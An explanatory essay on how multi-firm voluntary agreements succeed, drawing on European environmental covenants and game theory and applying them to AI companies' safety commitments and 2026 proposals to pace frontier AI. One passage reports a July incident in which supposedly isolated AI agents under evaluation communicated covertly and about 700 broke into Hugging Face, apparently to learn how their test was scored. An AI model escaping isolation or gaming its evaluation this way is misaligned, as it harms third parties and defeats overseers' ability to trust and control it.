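# What makes multi-firm agreements on safety and public benefit work

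## What multi-firm agreements are and how their success is judged

A multi-firm agreement is a joint commitment by several competing companies to do, or refrain from doing, the same thing for a public purpose. Chemical manufacturers have made such agreements about the safety of their plants, and carmakers about scrapped vehicles. Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have made agreements about testing those models for dangers. The law usually doesn't require firms to join. According to the European Environment Agency's *Environmental Agreements* (1997), national authorities in the European Union had concluded more than 300 agreements with industry by 1996 on environmental matters alone. Much of the method for judging multi-firm agreements comes from evaluations of these European ones.

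### Four kinds of agreement

*Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998), a survey for the intergovernmental body OECD, sorts voluntary arrangements by how large a part public authorities play: commitments that firms make by themselves, schemes that a public body designs, and agreements that the two sides negotiate. The first category can usefully be split further, because companies that each write their own promise are in a different position from companies that adopt a common text.

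Parallel unilateral pledges are promises that firms make separately on the same subject. From September 2023, several AI companies published policies on how they would test their models for severe risks and respond to the results, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Under these policies, no company had obligations to the others, so at that stage the policies were at most a starting point for a multi-firm agreement.

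An industry code is a set of common rules that a trade association writes and its members adopt. The best-known example is Responsible Care, which the Canadian chemical industry started in 1984 after accidents at Seveso in Italy and elsewhere turned the public against the industry. Industry associations in more than 30 countries later adopted the code.

In a public scheme, a government body sets the standard and each firm chooses whether to adopt it. The European Union's Eco-Management and Auditing Scheme has worked this way since 1993. A firm that reviews its sites, runs an improvement programme and has both examined by outsiders may advertise that it takes part.

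In a negotiated agreement, industry and a government bargain over the terms, which usually include a target and a timetable. In 1993 the Dutch chemical industry agreed with three ministries and several local authorities to cut emissions of dozens of substances by set amounts by 1995, 2000 and 2010. In return, the government generally holds back a new law or tax for as long as industry is on track to meet its targets.

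These labels don't reliably show how strict an agreement is. In the sample that Börkey and Lévêque report, 97% of German negotiated agreements had no legal force, while 90% of Dutch ones were legally binding. Responsible Care also varied by country. Outside inspectors visited Canadian plants from 1993, whereas the French version only recommended its codes of practice and had firms report on themselves.

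### Why a kept promise is not enough

Firms can meet the target they agreed to even if the agreement caused little of the improvement. Suppose an industry emits 100 units of a pollutant a year, and its firms promise to cut that by 20%. By the deadline, emissions have fallen to 80, so the firms have kept their promise. But if they were already replacing old equipment to save fuel, and this alone would have brought emissions down to 83, the agreement caused only 3 of the 20 units of reduction.

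The 83 in this example is the counterfactual: what would have happened without the agreement. Call it B, call the target T and the actual result C. The effect of the agreement is B − C, which splits into two parts:

B − C = (B − T) − (C − T)

The agreement's ambition, B − T, is how far its terms go beyond what firms would have done anyway. The compliance shortfall, C − T, is how far the firms missed what they promised. In the example, the ambition is 3 and the shortfall is zero.

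A second industry has the same starting point and trend, but its firms promise to reach 60 and only get to 70. The agreement's ambition was 23 and its effect is 13, more than four times the effect of the first agreement, which everybody kept. Critics will still call it a failure because the firms missed their target by 10 points. A third industry with the same trend could promise to reach 85, do nothing, and beat its target, because the trend alone would take it to 83.

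Börkey and Lévêque make the same distinction between a target's ambition and its implementation, but they judge ambition by a stricter standard. They compare the target with the one that would best balance the benefits of cleaner air or water against the cost of achieving it. Hardly anyone can calculate that ideal target, so evaluators mostly compare the actual target with what would have happened without the agreement.

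It is hard to measure how much difference an agreement made. The European Environment Agency set out three possible baselines for its case studies. The best was the policy that the government would have adopted instead of the agreement. The second best was business as usual, with no agreement and no new policy. The weakest was the situation on the day the agreement began, which assumes that nothing would have changed without it. The agency had no data for the best baseline in any of its six cases, and for several it had to use the weakest. It used the word "effectiveness" only for comparisons with business as usual and called a before-and-after difference an "improvement".

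The choice of baseline made a large difference in judging the Dutch chemical agreement. After the agreement began, emissions fell for all but four of the pollutants it covered. But when the agency compared emissions with a rough projection of the earlier trend, it found extra reductions for only 33 of 61 pollutants, which is still a respectable result.

The German industry pledge on global warming fares worse. In 1996 German trade associations pledged to cut energy use or carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by 20% between 1990 and 2005. According to figures that Börkey and Lévêque cite, German industry improved its energy efficiency by 1.8% a year from 1970 to 1993, but the agreement required an average of only 1.2% a year from 1987 to 2005. Over those eighteen years, the required rate compounds to a cut of about 20%, while the earlier rate would have produced a cut of about 28%.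 Some of the cuts also came before the pledge. Cement makers, whose target was a 20% cut from 1987 levels, had already achieved 15% by 1994.

Past trends can mislead, as the agency itself warned, because an industry may use up its cheap savings. A second yardstick was a forecast of industrial emissions with no further climate policy, which all parties in an inquiry commission of the German parliament had accepted. Both versions of industry's pledge fell short of that forecast, so on this evidence the ambition was zero or less. The agency wrote before any monitoring results existed, so its criticism concerns the target and not what firms later did.

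Firms can also comply fully with an agreement that changes little, because they might have acted the same way without it. German firms did better than their targets in an agreement to phase out CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. Börkey and Lévêque report this as a great success, and add that substitutes were available at the same price and that consumers were pressing for the change. It is unclear how much of the phase-out would have happened without the agreement.

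Governments should worry most about the comparison with alternative policy. In exchange for the 1996 pledge, the German government shelved rules on waste heat and energy audits. Industry made the pledge mainly to avoid those rules and an energy tax, which the agency judged would have given firms stronger reasons to save energy. In the example above, if a tax would have cut emissions to 75, an agreement that reached 80 beat business as usual by 3 points but left emissions 5 points higher than the tax would have. This comparison holds only if the government would have imposed the tax, which is often disputed.

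Firms have a motive to seek weak targets. In *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, Barth, Brau and colleagues distinguish two ways a company can gain by heading off regulation. It can secure a weaker target, at the public's expense, or the freedom to meet the same target more cheaply, which may benefit both the company and the public. Readers cannot tell which occurred from a report that all signatories complied.

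### The main AI agreements

AI companies have entered into a run of joint commitments since 2023, nearly all of them about procedures and not about measurable outcomes.

| Date | Agreement | Who signed | What they promised | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Eight commitments on testing, security, labelling and reporting | Nobody |
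| September 2023 | The same, with revised wording | Eight more firms, among them Adobe, IBM and Nvidia | The same eight commitments | Nobody |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 firms from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East; four more in February 2025 | To publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and to stop if a model's risks cannot be kept below them | Nobody |
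| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others; Meta declined | Steps that show compliance with the EU's AI Act on transparency, copyright and safety | The European Commission, through the AI Act |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Nobody |

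The newest agreement, an AI accord, has no penalties, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). However, its signatories have since accepted first deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

In the September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies committed to red-team every major new model, which means having experts attack it to find dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also agreed to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, and to guard the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images,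 and publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do. Finally, they committed to prioritise research on risks to society and to build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some commitments are easy to check, such as a promise to publish a report with a new model. But a promise to "invest in" security or "work toward" sharing information sets no amount or date, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking it.

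Some of the promises apply to particular models, and the scope clause determines which ones. The July version covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a phrase Ee and O'Brien quote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore have released one new model after another without triggering these promises. The September version instead covers any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version applied these promises to models already on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

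Ee and O'Brien also pointed out that the July text committed companies to test for dangers but included no rule on how the results should affect the decision to release a model. It also had no rule on when a company may publish a model's weights for anyone to download.

The Seoul commitments partly filled the first gap. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, copy in AGORA) commits each company to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and say how it will keep risks below them. If a company cannot keep risks below its thresholds, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish a framework covering all this by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined that month.

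That promise is more ambitious than any in the White House text, but each signatory decides how demanding its own version is. The company picks the thresholds, may revise its approach as long as it gives public reasons, and may withhold commercially sensitive details if disclosing them would do disproportionate harm. Two companies can therefore both comply fully even though one has promised far more than the other. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments but told reporters that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

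Judging the effect of the Seoul summit commitments requires estimating what the companies would have done anyway. There is no earlier trend to extend, as there is with emissions, so the evidence has to come from dates and from comparisons between firms. Several companies had published safety policies before the summit, so the promise to publish one added little for them and required something new mainly from firms that had none. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published policies, but the count doesn't show how many of them wrote one because of Seoul.

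It is similarly hard to tell whether the White House commitments caused the companies to act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised to set up or join an industry body for sharing safety practices, and they launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the July announcement. It was presumably in preparation before they made the promise. Perhaps talks with the White House prompted it, or perhaps the companies wanted one anyway. Ee and O'Brien also left open the larger question of whether the commitments would lead to regulation or get in its way.

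### What to ask of any agreement

Outsiders can rarely measure the counterfactual directly, so it helps to examine the features that raise or lower ambition and compliance. One is which firms join. The German climate pledge covered about 70% of industrial energy use, whereas a tax would have covered all of it. Another is the law, lawsuit or loss of business that firms expect if they fail to agree or to deliver. Legality also matters, because competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves, even for a good cause.

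Agreements also differ in who can check compliance. In Canada, a team of four assessed each chemical plant under Responsible Care. Two members came from outside the industry, including one from the local community.

Agreements also differ in the penalty for a breach. The Canadian chemical association could expel a member that ignored its code, but had not done so by 1998. In Denmark, firms could pay a reduced carbon dioxide tax if they carried out energy savings identified by an independent audit. A firm that failed to do so owed the full tax from then on and had to repay the tax reduction it had already received.

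## Why competing firms need an agreement, and how many must join

A company that thinks its industry is taking too much risk can be more careful on its own, but whether it does depends largely on what it would lose to rivals that carry on as before. Game theorists distinguish two versions of this problem, which call for different kinds of agreement.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

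Take two companies that each choose between restraint and racing. The table gives one company's payoff, in arbitrary units, for each combination of choices.

| Game and choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 5 | 1 |
| Assurance game: restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Assurance game: race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. In the assurance game, a company that races alone gets only 2, perhaps because customers leave or because an accident would hurt the company too. Each company then prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. But both may still race, because neither wants to be the only one holding back.

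How much trust does restraint require? Three researchers then at OpenAI gave a general answer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, write p for the probability that a company assigns to its rival's cooperation. Cooperating is rational when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Here a is the company's payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone, and d when both defect. With the numbers for the assurance game, cooperating is rational once p exceeds 0.5. If b were −2 instead of 0, p would have to exceed 0.75. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is not rational at any value of p.

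In an assurance game, firms mainly need information about each other. A public commitment with a common starting date may be enough, provided each firm can see that the others are keeping to it. Being sure of every rival gets harder as the number of firms grows. If a company has five rivals, and each is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all five will is only 59%.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone achieves nothing, because each firm gains by breaking it even if it is sure the others will keep theirs. The agreement therefore has to change the payoffs. In the table, a penalty of more than 2 on any signatory that races would make restraint the better choice whatever its rival did.

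Public statements are poor evidence of which game firms are playing, and the sacrifices firms make are better evidence. In both games every firm wants its rivals to hold back, so even a firm in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to praise restraint and then race.

There may also be no dilemma to solve. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants to a market sometimes do better than the pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. When being first brings little advantage, firms have less reason to cut corners. In drug-making, where speed does matter, Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive enough to prevent a race to the bottom.

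### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Rivals usually meet more than once, which can make restraint rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company shows restraint until it discovers that the other has raced, then races forever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a company places today on one unit of payoff next period. A patient company has a δ close to 1.

Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A company that cheats gets 5 in each of the L periods before its rival finds out, and 1 in every period after that. Cheating is therefore worth

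[5(1 − δ^L) + δ^L] / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^L, which simplifies to δ^L ≥ 0.5. Here δ^L is the weight the company gives, on the day it starts cheating, to payoffs on the day its rival finds out. δ must be at least 0.5 if detection takes one period and at least 0.84 if it takes four.

Slow detection can therefore undo an agreement between fairly patient firms, and in AI, detection may be very slow. The AI commentator Zvi points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI found out only after some of them had attacked another company. If a company can miss this in its own systems, its competitors would presumably take even longer to notice it. Nathan Lambert, a writer on AI, says in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier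 of AI capability. If so, signatories to a slowdown could argue indefinitely about whether anyone had broken it.

The threat of retaliation has another weakness here. Rivals punish a cheat by racing, which the agreement was meant to prevent, so they might hesitate to carry out the threat.

A race with a decisive prize makes restraint harder to sustain in several ways, one of which is that the race may end before anyone can retaliate. Suppose a company would value a payoff next period at 0.95 of the same payoff today if it were sure the race would still be open, but it sees a 20% chance each period that someone will win outright. Its effective discount factor, δ, is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. Restraint then holds if rivals detect cheating within two periods, but fails if they need three.

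The prize also makes cheating more attractive. If a firm racing alone earned 21 per period instead of 5, the condition would become δ^L ≥ 0.9. A cheating firm's lead can also outlast the agreement. If the firm still earned 3 or more per period after its rivals resumed racing, no δ below 1 would satisfy the condition, because retaliation would leave the firm no worse off than if it had kept to the agreement.

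Askell and colleagues recognised this problem in 2019. They wrote that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once, which gives developers less reason to cooperate. They also called the case for a definite finishing line speculative and thought the race might go on indefinitely, with companies competing to stay ahead. The finishing line is still uncertain, but there is now more reason to expect rapid progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors.

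### The smallest agreement that works

Some agreements can work without every firm joining. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) models a government that threatens to tax an industry's pollution unless total emissions fall to a target. Firms that join share the necessary cuts equally, and firms that stay out make no cuts. If the members reach the target, no firm pays the tax.

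In their simplest example, two identical firms emit 10 units each. The government wants a total of 16 and threatens a tax of $4 a unit, under which each firm would earn $64. If both firms join an agreement and cut to 8 units, each earns $96. If only one joins, it has to cut to 6 units to meet the target and earns $84, while the other free-rides, still emitting 10 units and earning $100. The lone member earns less than the free rider, but more than it would under the tax.

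The same reasoning gives a minimum membership for larger industries. Suppose meeting a joint target costs 120 in total, and each of six firms saves 30 if the industry avoids regulation. If n firms join and split the cost equally, each pays 120/n. Joining is worthwhile only if 120/n ≤ 30, so at least four firms must join.

| Members | Cost to each member | Net gain to each member | Net gain to each outsider |
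|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 10 | no outsiders |
| 5 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | −10, so the agreement fails | 0 |

An agreement of all six firms is unstable. A firm that leaves raises its gain from 10 to 30, and the other five still find the agreement worth continuing. A second firm can leave for the same reason. Departures stop at four members, because a fifth firm would not want to join and any member that left would trigger regulation of all six firms. Dawson and Segerson prove that, in their model, this minimum is the only stable membership at which firms meet the target.

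It can also be stable for no firm to join. A firm joining alone would have to pay 120 to save 30, so it stays out. Firms therefore have to coordinate even to reach the minimum. Each would rather be one of the two outsiders, and the model doesn't predict which four will end up paying.

The number of firms that must join depends on the background threat, meaning what firms expect if the agreement fails. If regulation would cost each firm 60, two members could meet the whole target and four firms could ride free. If it would cost each firm 20, all six would have to join, and below 20 no agreement would be possible. A stronger threat makes success easier but does not bring in more firms. Free riding also wastes money. In the two-firm example, profits before tax total $184 under the agreement and $192 under the tax, because under the agreement one firm makes all the cuts, including the expensive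 last ones.

McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, point out that earlier models of this kind left out the cost of enforcement. That cost can raise the number of firms that must join. If checking on members added 40 to the bill of 120, and members had to pay for it, five firms would no longer be enough and all six would have to join.

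Firms could try to prevent free riding by agreeing that nothing takes effect unless all six sign. In theory this works, since any firm that stayed out would lose its saving of 30. But if one firm refuses, the other five would still gain by going ahead without it, and the firm that refuses may count on that. If the five do insist on the condition, a single refusal releases everyone. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, recalls its author's view at the time that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge because some rival would always refuse.

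### Which outsiders matter

Dawson and Segerson assume identical firms. When firms differ in size, which firms stay out can matter more than how many do. Suppose regulation would cost two large firms 60 each and four small ones 15 each, so the industry's total saving from avoiding it is still 180. The two large firms could meet the target of 120 by themselves. But if one of them refused, the other five firms would all have to join and spend everything they saved.

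Dawson and Segerson cite a European Environment Agency finding that small and medium-sized firms often free-ride when a trade association makes an agreement. The agency thought this might do little harm to the environmental result but could jeopardise the agreement itself.

Members of a pollution agreement can make up for outsiders, because a tonne of emissions avoided counts the same whoever avoids it. Members can also make up for outsiders who don't fund shared safety research. But no company can slow down AI development on another's behalf. If the danger comes from the most capable unsafe model in the world, one outsider at the frontier can undo everyone else's restraint, while an outsider two years behind makes little difference for two years.

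Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The number of companies that must take part depends on how long the slowdown is to last. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a slowdown of a few weeks might need only the one or two leading companies. One lasting several months would need all the US frontier companies, and one lasting more than a year would need the Chinese companies as well. In practice, each group might be able to sustain a somewhat longer slowdown, since companies that learn from the leader's work may slow down when the leader does.

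People who favour pacing disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, concludes that international coordination is probably necessary.

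Chinese participation looked unlikely in September 2026. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposed slowdown as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei's intermediate step, an agreement limited to democratic countries, is easy to portray this way. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its lead, which would make a temporary agreement without China less risky than it sounds.

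Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another difficult group. Once a model is published, its developer cannot recall it or make users keep the safeguards, so an agreement on release standards binds the developer only until release. Zvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks.

Many of these developers believe that open publication is itself a public benefit, so not all of them are free riders. In July 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter urging the US government to protect open-source AI. The AI Daily Brief (2026) reported that OpenAI joined after a short delay and that Anthropic did not sign. A firm that sees little danger in its own conduct will see little value in mutual restraint, even if it comes to trust its rivals more.

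Some outsiders are Chinese developers that release open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came out around the time news broke of OpenAI's July security incident. Zvi reported in *AI #178* that the White House considered banning Chinese open models from the United States altogether. A ban could reduce these developers' American sales, but it would not stop them from training the next model.

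### The conditions for cooperation in 2026

Askell and colleagues drew five conditions for cooperation from their inequality. Companies are more likely to cooperate if:

- they trust each other to do the same (a higher p);
- they gain more from mutual cooperation (a higher a);
- they lose less when they cooperate alone (a higher b);
- they gain less by exploiting the cooperation of others (a lower c);
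- they suffer more when everyone defects (a lower d).

The events of 2026 moved some of these in favour of cooperation and others against it.

An incident in July made it easier to imagine the harm that could result if every firm defected. During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Early reports said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

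The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei argued that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic harm. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over much of the internet's computing equipment, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He also urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, since Anthropic and others had seen milder versions. This last point matters most for the theory, because the incident gives a company no reason to slow down if it thinks only a careless rival could have such an accident.

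On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to doing this regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, which he said would need government support for legal reasons. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified. Companies would keep training models throughout.

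He also argued that mutual restraint had become more valuable. In his view, companies could have made little use of the pause people called for in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the faults that matter. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in the models they have.

The replies were encouraging, at least in words. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded favourably. Alberto adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and reports that Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too. According to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 employees across every US frontier company had already signed a letter in July asking the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. Companies now knew that their rivals' leaders and many of their rivals' staff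 shared the worry, which would matter a good deal in an assurance game.

But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would have said much the same things. The companies' actual conduct has been mixed. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI later withheld a planned successor because of alignment failures (Zvi, *AI #188*). Both decisions cost it money. Yet Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI released Astra after outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. In November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models. These releases broke no promise, because pacing as Amodei defined it allows new models, but they aren't evidence of a common slowdown either.

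OpenAI's 2025 safety framework includes a rule that fits the assurance game rather well. As Rodriguez describes it, the rule allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A company that would hold back only as long as others did might write such a rule, but so might one that wanted an excuse to relax its requirements.

The remaining two conditions have probably worsened, with a company now losing more by holding back alone and gaining more by racing alone. Today, a company that pauses for a month gives its rivals about a month's progress. Rodriguez explains that if a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies working around the clock might make several months' progress in that time. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers put in. The commercial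 stakes have also grown. Karpf, who objects to letting the industry police itself, points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for pacing.

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month, the White House accord cleared the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. This gave them a chance to build trust, but the accord has no penalties, so it did not change what they stood to gain from racing.

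### What one company can do alone

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

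The AI Futures Project put Anthropic's delay of a single training run into its model of AI progress and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's other research and its competitors carried on during the delay.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The AI Futures Project expects this to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about 4 weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence. They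 explain that researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates depend heavily on one model of a future nobody has observed. They also measure only how long dangerous capabilities are delayed. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the public could benefit even though those capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

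Amodei's case for acting alone is mainly that one company's example can influence others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few recruits. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. In the inequality, b rises because a company that restrains itself when others don't may gain staff and reputation. Its example also raises p by giving rivals some reason to expect restraint in future. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, made soon after Anthropic's, is the best recent evidence for this.

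Zvi, who reports the recruiting story, likes the mechanism but doubts the strategy as a whole. To set this example, Anthropic stays at or near the front of the race, which pushes other companies to go faster as well as behave better. That trade-off is a bad one if even the best current practice is far from adequate, as he believes. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

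Tech Trenches raises a more practical objection. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic did mention a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something. But its products continued to appear on schedule, and its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay itself. Still, rivals learn most about a company's intentions from visible sacrifices that clearly hurt it, and this delay was hard to see and may not have hurt Anthropic much.

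Amodei doesn't claim that setting an example is enough, and has said that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His example has worked best where rivals lose little by following it. A rival that lets evaluators in loses some privacy, but one that copied the training delay would lose six weeks in a race where the leaders are only months apart.

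## What government contributes: a credible alternative and legal backing

Many companies will accept a rival's costly restraint to avoid a law that would cost them more, though few will copy it out of goodwill. A government can make such a law the alternative to an agreement. It can also give the agreement legal force, so that firms can't drop it when the public loses interest.

### How the chance of a law sets the terms

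Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a firm that bargains with a regulator while a law is possible but uncertain. The firm accepts a voluntary cut in pollution of a units only if

V(a) ≤ p · M

Here V(a) is the cost of making the cut by the firm's own methods, M is the cost of obeying the law, and p is the probability that the law will be passed if the two sides don't reach an agreement.

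Suppose a firm can voluntarily cut *a* units at a cost of *a*², while the law would require a cut of 10 units at a cost of 150. Cutting 10 units under an agreement would cost 100, because the firm could choose cheaper methods. If the firm thinks the law has a 40% chance of passing, refusing to agree costs it 60 on average, so it accepts any cut up to √60, or about 7.7 units. If the chance is 10%, refusing costs 15 on average, and the firm accepts at most about 3.9 units.

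That is a ceiling, and the firm will try to settle for less. How much less depends partly on what the government would accept. Suppose each unit is worth 30 to the public. The law would then bring a net benefit of 300 − 150 = 150, and a 40% chance of it is worth 60. An agreement on a units brings 30a − a², which exceeds 60 once a is above about 2.2. The same calculation for other probabilities gives these limits:

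| Chance of a law | Least the government would accept | Average cut without an agreement | Most the firm would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 4 | 7.7 |
| 70% | 4.0 | 7 | 10.2 |
| 100% | 6.3 | 10 | 12.2 |

The two sides settle somewhere between the least the government would accept and the most the firm would accept, depending on their bargaining power. Whichever side can make a final offer and walk away gets terms close to the other's limit.

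An agreement near the lower limit can be worse for the environment than no agreement. If a law has a 40% chance of passing, holding out for it would cut pollution by 4 units on average. The government might still accept an agreement that cuts only 3 units, because it costs the firm so much less that the net benefit rises from 60 to 81.

In an earlier companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) found that a greater threat of legislation generally produces a larger voluntary cut. A high enough probability of legislation makes the best outcome for society possible but does not guarantee it.

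When a government negotiates with several firms, the outcome may depend essentially on the firm most hostile to controls. Manzini (2000) calls this the "toughest firm principle" in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A government that insists on every firm's signature therefore gives the most hostile firm a great deal of influence.

### When an agreement stands in the way of a better law

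The calculation above treats p as fixed, but firms can lower it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that when it is expensive to campaign for a law, firms can head off the campaign by cutting some pollution first. They found that firms reduced releases of toxic chemicals where the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership of conservation groups. This measure is loose, since places with many conservationists may also have customers and workers who dislike pollution.

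Everyone can gain from early restraint because it avoids a political fight. But firms need to do only enough to make the fight not worthwhile. If a small early cut persuades campaigners to move to another issue, and the chance of a law drops from 40% to 10%, the largest cut the firm would accept in later talks falls from 7.7 units to 3.9.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may also turn to voluntary programmes because political opposition has already made a tax impossible. A weak programme of this kind does not displace a tax, and abolishing it would not make one more likely. Whether an agreement displaces a law depends on whether the government could have passed that law before it made the deal. The German climate pledge of 1996 probably did displace regulation, since the government shelved planned rules in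 return for it.

### How the Dutch made an industry's promise binding on each firm

The Netherlands used negotiated agreements, called covenants, for much of its environmental policy. In *Negotiation-based Policy Instruments and Performance*, Bressers, de Bruijn and colleagues (2011) studied why some covenants achieved more than others.

The covenants dealt with a common weakness of collective promises, that no single firm owes anything in particular. *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2002) describes the steps. From 1989, a national plan approved by parliament set long-term limits on pollution. The government divided these limits into targets for each sector and negotiated a covenant with the sector's firms. Each covenant had the status of a contract under private law. In the chemical industry, each firm had to submit a plan every four years showing what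 it would do towards the sector's target.

The last step was the firm's environmental permit. If the licensing authority found the plan acceptable, the firm got a more flexible permit procedure. The permit made the firm's share of the target a condition for running its plant, and the authority could enforce that condition whatever other firms did. A firm without an acceptable plan had to go through the ordinary procedure.

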